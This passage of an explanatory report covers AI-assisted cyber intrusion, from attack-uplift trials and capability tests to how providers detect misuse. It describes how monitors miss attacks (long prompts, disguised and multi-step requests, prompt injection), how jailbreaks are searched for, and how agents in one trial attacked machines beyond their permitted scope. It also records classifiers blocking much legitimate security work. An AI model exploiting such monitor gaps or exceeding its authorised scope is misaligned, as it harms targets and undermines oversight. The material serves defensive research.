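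Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's report, the most common route. That figure counts every breach that began with a vulnerability, whether or not anyone used AI, but the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credits AI with helping hackers in all of them. The report also contains a more ordinary explanation, which is that attackers had more unfixed vulnerabilities to exploit, with or without AI. The median organisation had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to fix than a year earlier. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

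Other statistics also don't show how much AI contributed. IBM (2026), which sponsored a study of breaches at 602 organisations, reports that ransomware incidents rose from 34% to 39% and adds that attackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale their work. Both statements may be true without AI explaining the rise. Mandiant judges that AI did not directly cause most of the intrusions of 2025. Its staff investigate break-ins, but they too see mainly what the attacker left behind.

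The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that incident and threat reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. At Calder Freight, investigators might find a login from an unfamiliar address, a script on the file server and a large transfer of data at night. The invoice that fooled the clerk would look much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Malware that contacts a model while it runs leaves a record of the connection, but most of the uses in Anthropic's study happen earlier, on the attacker's own machine. Many victims also keep details secret, so Verizon often has incomplete information about a case.

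Verizon's breach data also stop in November 2025, the month Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002. They are good evidence that AI had not transformed intrusion by then, but they do not cover the operations of 2026.

### Trials with and without AI

An experiment can compare people who have access to AI models with people who don't, a comparison that incident data lack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All participants worked on three chains of attack against practice systems.

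Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts. The results therefore reflect the models' restrictions as well as their abilities, and an attacker using a less restricted model might gain more.

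The participants used the models as chatbots, and the models were out of date by the time RAND published the results in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of giving the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Its operators supplied no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The tests were not entirely independent, because in at least one case a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

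Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They did not test this with novices, but a novice has little to get wrong in a task that the agent can complete almost alone. This is the best evidence that models have given some people a new ability, though it applies only to practice systems that nobody was defending.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from November 2026 in a less structured setting. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs by penetration-testing experience and gave each person eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. One member of each pair had Claude Code, which the researchers had connected to a DeepSeek model that seldom refused such work. Nobody told the participants which flaws to look for, and they had to get from the outer part of the network to the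 inner part on their own.

Testers with the agent reported an average of 15.3 valid findings, against 5.6 for those without it. Their mean score, which weighted findings by severity, was 66 against 27, and the assisted tester did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers obtained a finding in the inner network, compared with three of the 20 others. The agent therefore greatly increased the chance of success, the third factor in the formula, for people who already had some skill. However, someone working without AI got the highest individual score.

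Yu and colleagues also had the agent attack the network once on its own. It scored 76, better than the average assisted human, but never got into the inner network. RAND's challenges had a defined goal and an obvious end, while this network required decisions about where to go next. Human participants often made those decisions, as GTG-1002's operators did. A single run with one model is not enough to show that agents in general need such help.

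Of the 20 assisted testers, 15 also attacked machines outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 unassisted testers. This matters to a company that hires a tester. Criminals have no permitted area to stay within, but an agent that attacks machines beyond its intended target may give defenders more activity to notice.

It is still unclear who benefits most. RAND's results suggest that novices do, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained from AI agents and weaker ones did worse in a competition where 120 teams used them and 958 did not. The teams with AI were not a random sample of competitors, however, and may have differed from the rest in other ways. RAND's trial was better designed, but it tested older tools.

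### What the models can do by themselves

AISI's own tests measure what a model can achieve without a human attacker. Some are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text as proof. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

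Such exercises test single skills, so AISI also built simulated company networks. An attack on one of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. AISI reported that in tests in the first half of 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave the models their initial access, and the networks were small and undefended. The results show that a model can complete a long attack, but not that it can do so while a security team is trying to remove it from the network.

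AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length grows nearly threefold in a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend and scored close to 100% on the test suite, so the suite has little room left to measure better models.

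These results show more capability than attackers are documented to have used, since the attackers in Anthropic's reports had weaker models than Mythos. Restricting access can maintain that gap only for a while. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 had in February, and estimated the lag behind the leading closed models at four to seven months. Opus 4.6 was among the models that solved RAND's challenges, so an attacker can probably get similar help from a model that no provider monitors.

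### A better measurement

A better trial would randomly assign people of known skill to work either with a current coding agent or with the search engines, published exploits and scanning programs that attackers already have. Some of the targets would have defenders who could detect the intruder and respond, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend. The researchers would count victims and hours of human work as well as success per target, because success per target alone would not show that a group had gone from one victim to six. They would also have to repeat the trial with new models, since RAND's first results quickly became outdated. Aguirre and colleagues suggest concentrating on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help would soon produce many more successful attacks.

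Researchers need records from real attacks to find out how many people take up computer crime because it has become easier, since trials with volunteers cannot show this. Providers hold some of these records and victims hold the rest. Aguirre and colleagues propose a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. After the attack on Calder Freight, for instance, investigators could supply the times of the intrusion and the addresses involved, and providers could search for matching agent sessions before deleting their logs. If no provider found a match, the attackers might have used an open-weight model, or no model.

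## How do providers detect an attack in the traffic to their models?

Searching old logs helps only after a victim has noticed something. To stop an attack earlier, a provider has to find it in its own traffic, where almost every session is harmless and many of the suspicious ones come from people doing legitimate work. Providers therefore check requests in several stages. The first checks use little enough computation to run on every request, and slower checks that need more computation run only on requests that still look suspicious.

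### One request, several checks

Suppose the criminals interested in Calder Freight ask an OpenAI model to write a working exploit for the flaw in the company's delivery website. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model in September 2026, describes the checks the request would go through.

The model itself may refuse a harmful request. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests that break the company's cybersecurity rules, even when they come as a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards. In one OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Because the prompts were aimed at models like Sol, the gap probably exaggerates the improvement. Astra still gave unsafe help with about one prompt in twelve, and a real attacker can keep trying.

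A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. While the model writes its answer, the probe looks for signs that harmful content is coming. If it finds them, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then either continues or ends. OpenAI applies this pause only to higher-risk uses.

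Every conversation also passes through a fast classifier that decides whether the messages concern cybersecurity. The classifier has to miss as few cybersecurity conversations as possible. It sends those it finds to a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which applies the company's rules to the answer and blocks it if the risk is high. Even a question about patches from Calder Freight's IT manager could be sent to the reasoner, which has to distinguish the manager from criminals.

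These checks can all stop an answer before the user receives all of it. The other checks run afterwards and look at accounts instead of single answers. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI reviews it with further automated tools and, in some cases, has a person read the material. OpenAI may learn more about a user from repeated attempts to link exploits together, for example, than from any one request. It can then restrict or ban the account. On later requests, it can also switch the user to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use requests, and let its monitors see more of the user's activity at once.

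Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Guru and colleagues write that real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models block individual requests for activity such as ransomware development or mass data theft. The 832 banned accounts in their study were identified by automated safeguards and Anthropic's human investigators. Anthropic also uses what investigators learn to update its automated safeguards. After the study, it extended its classifiers and probes to techniques that were common among the highest-risk accounts, and it is developing signals to detect agents that carry out many steps or choose their next move without a human.

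These safeguards do not help where a provider has not turned them on. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal OpenAI evaluation. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

### How a probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to predict the next token. The activations carry information about the text's meaning, and a probe takes them as its input.

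To build a simple probe, researchers run many harmful and harmless texts through the model and record the activations. A training procedure then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted total tends to come out high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. The probe converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the activations for one token, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, if a model had only three activations per token, with values of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, and the weights were 0.5, 2 and 1 and b was −1.5, the total would be 0.1 + 3 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.2 and the score would be 0.77. A provider with a threshold of 0.7 would treat the token as a warning. Real models have thousands of activations per token, and many probes use more elaborate formulas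 based on the same principle.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. The alternative is a *text monitor*, a second language model that reads the conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a text monitor can double the cost of a service if it is as capable as the model it monitors.

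### When the traffic changes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were less reliable when the traffic differed from their training examples, especially when it was longer. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request was surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code.

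A simple probe scores a prompt by averaging over all its tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the average over a million tokens. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A version that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed 0.4%, but a few stray tokens could trigger it, and it flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

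The researchers came closest to solving the problem of length. The selected probe missed 9% of short, plain attacks, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of requests that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a text monitor, missed 14% of the multi-message attacks and 21% of the disguised requests, but it flagged 14% of short, legitimate security questions, twice as many as the probe.

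The researchers then combined the two, so that the probe cleared prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and passed the rest to the language model. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, and one version outperformed the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking may not hold. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. However, the study covered only what users send, and an agent's session also contains the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results of its tools.

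### A probe for coding agents

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for such sessions, built at Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe keeps a running summary of the session, so each token's score also depends on what came before it. The researchers divided the sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled every chunk separately. They wanted the score to rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refused, and rise again if it later gave in.

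The researchers trained the probe on data from real use, from outside suppliers and from an automated attacker that they built to misuse agents in many settings. They set the alarm thresholds so that at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set would trigger an alarm. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. The best-known comparison in the study, a text monitor running on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the same 5% limit, caught 72.7%.

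The comparison favours the probe somewhat. The researchers trained it on more than a million labels that a language model had produced, using several calls per chunk, and tested it on labels produced the same way. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, had no such training and got one call per chunk. The 93.1% therefore measures how well the probe reproduces the labelling model's output. The score excludes chunks that the labelling model could not clearly classify, which may well have been the dual-use cases that are hardest for a provider to judge.

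The text monitors did better than the probe on single requests outside any session when few false alarms were allowed. With the thresholds unchanged, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

The probe slowed the model slightly. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe reduced output by 0.6% when it ran on its own graphics processor. When it shared one with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. These figures include the slowdown from blocking in real time, because Alfano and colleagues held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it.

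They also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. Of all attempts, 8.27% had succeeded without the probe, and 0.56% would have succeeded without setting off its alarm. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, and even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A monitor that catches 93% of attacks can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of a million sessions are harmful. The monitor flags 93 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, that makes about 50,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in more than 500 is genuine. The share of alarms that are genuine is called *precision*:

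precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If one in 10,000 sessions is harmful, and a monitor flags 93% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones, its precision (the share of flagged sessions that are harmful) is 0.19%.

A second stage helps a great deal. If a more expensive monitor examines only the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 84 true alarms and 500 false ones remain, and precision rises to 14%. At ten minutes per session, human reviewers would need about 97 hours to read them all, compared with more than 8,000 hours for everything the first stage flagged.

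The result also depends heavily on what the harmless sessions are like. Alfano and colleagues used difficult ones in their main test, and the probe flagged 5.44% of them. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. The table applies both rates to the same million invented sessions.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, flags 5% of harmless sessions | 93 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
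| The same, with a second stage | 84 | 500 | 14% |
| One stage, flags 0.56% of harmless sessions | 93 | 5,599 | 1.6% |
| The same, with a second stage | 84 | 56 | 60% |

The lower rows better represent a service used mostly by programmers. In all four rows, the 93% is applied to sessions, although the researchers measured it on chunks. The second stage may also do worse than the table shows, because the harmless sessions that reach it are the ones that most resemble attacks.

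The precision a provider needs depends on what it does after an alarm. A one-second pause does little harm to an innocent user, so a probe with poor precision can still be useful for triggering one. Banning a user requires far better evidence. Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement in their scoring, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

Looking at an account over time adds evidence, but an innocent user can set off the same false alarm repeatedly. Calder Freight's IT manager, who checks the same server every Monday, may set off the same alarm each time. Repeated alarms are therefore weaker evidence of an attack than they would be if false alarms were random, because few innocent users would then set off several.

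### Why intrusion is hard to recognise

Dual-use requests look the same whether an attacker or a security professional sends them. Anthropic has published the categories that the classifiers on its Fable models use to handle such requests. The classifiers are meant to always block requests for ransomware, other malware and the removal of stolen data. They are also meant to block requests for exploit development, penetration testing and movement through a network, which security professionals do every day. Anthropic calls this second group "high-risk dual use" and expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

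Anthropic classes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk dual use. It would prefer to allow many of these requests, but blocks a large share of them as a "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Requests for help with secure programming, patching and reading logs should be allowed, although some of these are blocked too. Calder Freight's IT manager could probably get help installing the March patch, but might be refused help with the scan that would show the patch was missing.

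Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the classifiers made Fable 5 fall back to a more restricted response in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified interventions, so it is an upper limit on how often they disrupted legitimate work. A rate just under 5% would still mean tens of thousands of interruptions in a million sessions. In September 2026 Anthropic slightly relaxed the rules for Fable 5.1, allowing it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its newest public model, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards, and organisations that pass a check can apply for Mythos 5.2.

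An attacker can also divide the work into steps that are each permissible, and a monitor that checks one step at a time may flag none of them. The threats OpenAI says it plans for include users who combine such steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors can tell when such a divided task becomes harmful. The benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts and covers misuse in general, not only intrusion. In the divided tasks, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In one transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls between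 the agent's first harmful decision and the completion of the goal, here between messages 25 and 68.

When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most of the 17 monitor set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. The monitors that judged the agent's actions did best on timing, but even they raised their first alarm in the right period in only 33 to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that had not yet hurt anyone.

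An early alarm is much better for a victim than a late one, so the timing results look worse than they are. The 10% limit on false alarms is a bigger worry, because it would allow about 100,000 of them in a million sessions. The benchmark does not show how many attacks these monitors would catch under a limit low enough for a provider to use. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real sessions may look different.

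Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors often flag conversations in which the model has refused. They made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of these versions. Blocking such a conversation achieves little because the model has already refused, but a reviewer assessing the account might still want to know about the request.

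Sometimes the account holder is not the attacker. An agent may read an email or web page that contains hidden instructions and follow them, an attack called *prompt injection*. In tests, monitors that looked for harmful intent in the conversation were hardly better than chance at recognising these cases. A monitor that judged the agent's actions caught nearly all of them.

Attackers may also claim to have the target company's permission. A monitor can't confirm this with the company, but the provider can look for contradictions, such as a supposed employee who tries to break into 20 unrelated companies. It can also check who the customer is before allowing the work, though this can fail if a criminal takes over a trusted user's account, which OpenAI includes in its list of threats.

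### Testing the safeguards against people who want to beat them

In an internal test described by The Hacker News, Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of attack tasks. The model did not try to evade the safeguards, so the test shows that the classifiers recognise ordinary attacks but is weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and got no help with harmful requests, but each request was a single message, whereas an intrusion takes many messages.

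OpenAI used an automated search to look for new jailbreaks of Astra. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single graphics processor. It found jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private testing firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI still expects that any model of this type will have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and it aims to make them hard to find.

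Anthropic has proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw would have been serious at that time but would rate 0 today, because scanners already detect it.

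### What the provider cannot see

Real-time checks need only the current conversation, so providers can run them even for customers with zero data retention. Zero retention limits later checks more, because investigators cannot reread sessions that were not kept, and a provider that learns to recognise a new kind of attack cannot search those customers' earlier traffic for it.

Even if a provider keeps logs for 30 days, that may be too short. If an investigator discovers a campaign in its third month, the logs from the first two may be gone, unless an earlier alarm led the provider to save those sessions. Keeping logs longer would help the investigator, but it would also leave more of other users' confidential work on the provider's computers, and privacy law may limit how long the provider can keep them.

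Even when a provider can see the traffic, it may be hard to group requests into sessions. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for agents that exceed their users' instructions. According to the company's system card, some programs send each request without an identifier that ties it to a conversation. The monitor can check these requests one by one, but it cannot join them into a complete session or pause that session automatically. A monitor for deliberate misuse would face the same difficulty if it needed the whole sequence.

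Some people use a provider's model through another company's product. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API can attach a "safety identifier" to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one offender without cutting off everyone else. This works only if the company uses the identifier and can tell its users apart, which it may fail to do when a criminal signs up under several names.

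A provider may have even less information when a cloud company resells its model. The reseller may know who pays, where they connect from and what other services they rent, while the provider knows how the model behaves and what an attack on it looks like. Whether either can see the prompts depends on their contract and the customer's settings. Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies to access through resellers, which partly closes this gap for its most capable models.

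Only those who run a model can use a probe on it, because nobody else has the activations. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding their probe to two widely used programs for running models, so a company that hosts a model for others could install it. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines have no reason to install it.

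## How do providers tell a defender from an attacker?

A penetration tester hired by Calder Freight and the criminals who want the company's money may both ask a model for an exploit for the delivery website. The wording of such a dual-use request is not enough to decide who should get help, so Anthropic points to context, meaning who is doing the work and what authorisation they have.

When a defender and an attacker ask for the same exploit, a provider can refuse both, help both, or find out more about the person asking. Suppose that 1,000 people ask, ten of them attackers, and that a check on identity and purpose admits 80% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. The provider would then help 792 defenders and one attacker, and refuse 198 defenders and nine attackers.

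| Policy | Defenders helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 990 | 10 |
| Check first | 792 | 1 |

Compared with helping everyone, the check excludes nine attackers and 198 defenders. It is worthwhile only if the average excluded attacker would have done more than 22 times as much harm with the model as the average excluded defender would have prevented. Both amounts count only what the person could not have done with the next-best tool. The condition is plausible for a model that writes exploits no other tool can write, but hard to believe for help that is also in a textbook.

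*Verified access* schemes loosen a model's restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run one.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity program in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

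OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrated the levels of access OpenAI offered in May. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published vulnerability and instead offered ways to detect affected software. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of defenders, built a program to do so. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

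The sample request included no evidence that the user had permission to attack the website. OpenAI had checked the user and relied on them to choose a legitimate target.

The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. People without approval can still use the ordinary models to write secure code, review code and patch it.

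Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on GPT-6.2 Astra. Red also includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, so a self-employed researcher normally has to choose between OpenAI's strongest public model with its usual restrictions and a weaker model with fewer restrictions.

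In May, OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked verified users from using its models to steal passwords, hide from defenders, keep secret access to a network, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. Some safeguards remain even in Red. OpenAI's current rules also forbid any work without the system owner's permission, and members may not pass their access on to customers.

Individuals must be adults. They must also pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security work and explain what they want the model for.

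OpenAI also requires members to protect their accounts. Since 1 June 2026, individuals using its most permissive models have had to turn on the Advanced Account Security setting. Organisations could instead attest that their staff log in by a method that resists phishing. OpenAI has since extended the rule to all individual members and required each to have at least one physical security key, with a deadline of 1 October for existing members. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy off it, and it responds only to the genuine website. A false login page like the one that fooled Calder Freight's clerk would therefore capture nothing an attacker could reuse. A member who turns the setting off can lose approval and have to verify again.

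### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's scheme had a single level until 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, now describes three:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
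| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

All three tiers include the Mythos models. In each, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will miss attackers who don't state their intent. Anthropic (2026) told an approved member by email in September that developing ransomware would stay blocked whatever the member's status.

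An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration number. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs further evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a recent sample of its work or a client reference.

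A company's in-house testers must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Because this is a promise about future tests, Anthropic cannot tell from it whether a particular test has approval. Honest testers can also go beyond what they have permission to attack, as most of those using a coding agent did in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

The testing firm that Calder Freight hires would need a second approval, because membership covers only work on the member's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Under the client-work arrangement suited to testing firms, the firm's staff operate the model and Calder Freight receives only the finished report.

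Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, although some organisations are exempt. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as specialists accepting closer surveillance in return for a model without its filters. Some filters remain, but the surveillance is a drawback for penetration testers, whose sessions may describe a client's unfixed weaknesses in detail.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team Access decisions. It reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no target time for those decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

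### Google's Fairwind Program

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) limited a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. On 2 September, Flynn (2026) announced a larger scheme in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The partners can use the newer model inside CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws. Priority goes to governments, operators of essential services, and companies whose technology many others depend on.

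According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. For defence or academic research, partners may simulate attacks with authorisation, analyse malware and reverse-engineer software. They may give the model only to their internal security teams, must track who uses it and may not resell access. Organisations apply through Google's cloud sales staff, so the scheme suits a ministry or a telephone company better than a researcher working alone. Other cloud customers can use CodeMender with Google's public models.

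### How Anthropic restricted Mythos and then widened access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were among the first participants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

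By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the common criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members were in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access.

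Anthropic said in its June announcement that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Less than two weeks later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5, but without the safeguards. To release Fable, Anthropic widened the safety margin in its classifiers, which put much of the burden on legitimate security workers.

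In August, Anthropic offered some customers the results of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that large business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot tell the model to do anything else, such as write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. These limits greatly reduce what a malicious user can do, although a list of a company's unfixed flaws would still be valuable to anyone who stole it.

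The October changes to the verification programme opened Mythos 5.1 to individuals. In six months, access had grown from about 50 organisations to anyone with a paid account who could pass the checks for the Defense Access tier. People in that tier work under tighter restrictions than Glasswing's members, whom Anthropic is moving into Specialized Access.

Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) dates the essay to 30 November. The pause does not rule out another restricted release like the one in April.

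### Defenders whom the filters block

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". The company reported earlier that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions, but a low overall rate is compatible with blocking most security work. If one session in 20 involves security work, the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and the overall rate would still be only 5%. A security researcher needs to know the rate for legitimate security work, which Anthropic has not given.

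Verified members can still have their work interrupted. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block work a member's tier allows. Members can report a mistaken block through a special form, and the company says it reviews each report. OpenAI asks members to contact its support staff, who cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI once removed some individuals' Blue access because of its own technical error. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

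Neither company's guidance for members gives the number of applications, rejections, mistaken blocks or successful appeals. Anthropic's two-day target suggests that delays need not be long, but it doesn't show how long they actually last, and a researcher responding to a live intrusion may not have two days. The most useful figures would be the share of rejected applicants whom the company later accepts and the time it takes to correct a mistaken block.

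Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argues in *AI #173* that filters cannot separate defensive skills from offensive ones, because a model skilled at writing secure code necessarily understands how to break insecure code. He argues that a provider would have to remove much of the model's ability to program to block every route around its classifiers. This is a strong argument against expecting a filter to separate the two skills, but verified access does not require separating them. It gives both skills to selected people and leaves the public with a filter that makes mistakes, so whether it is acceptable depends on whom the provider selects.

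### Large firms and allied countries

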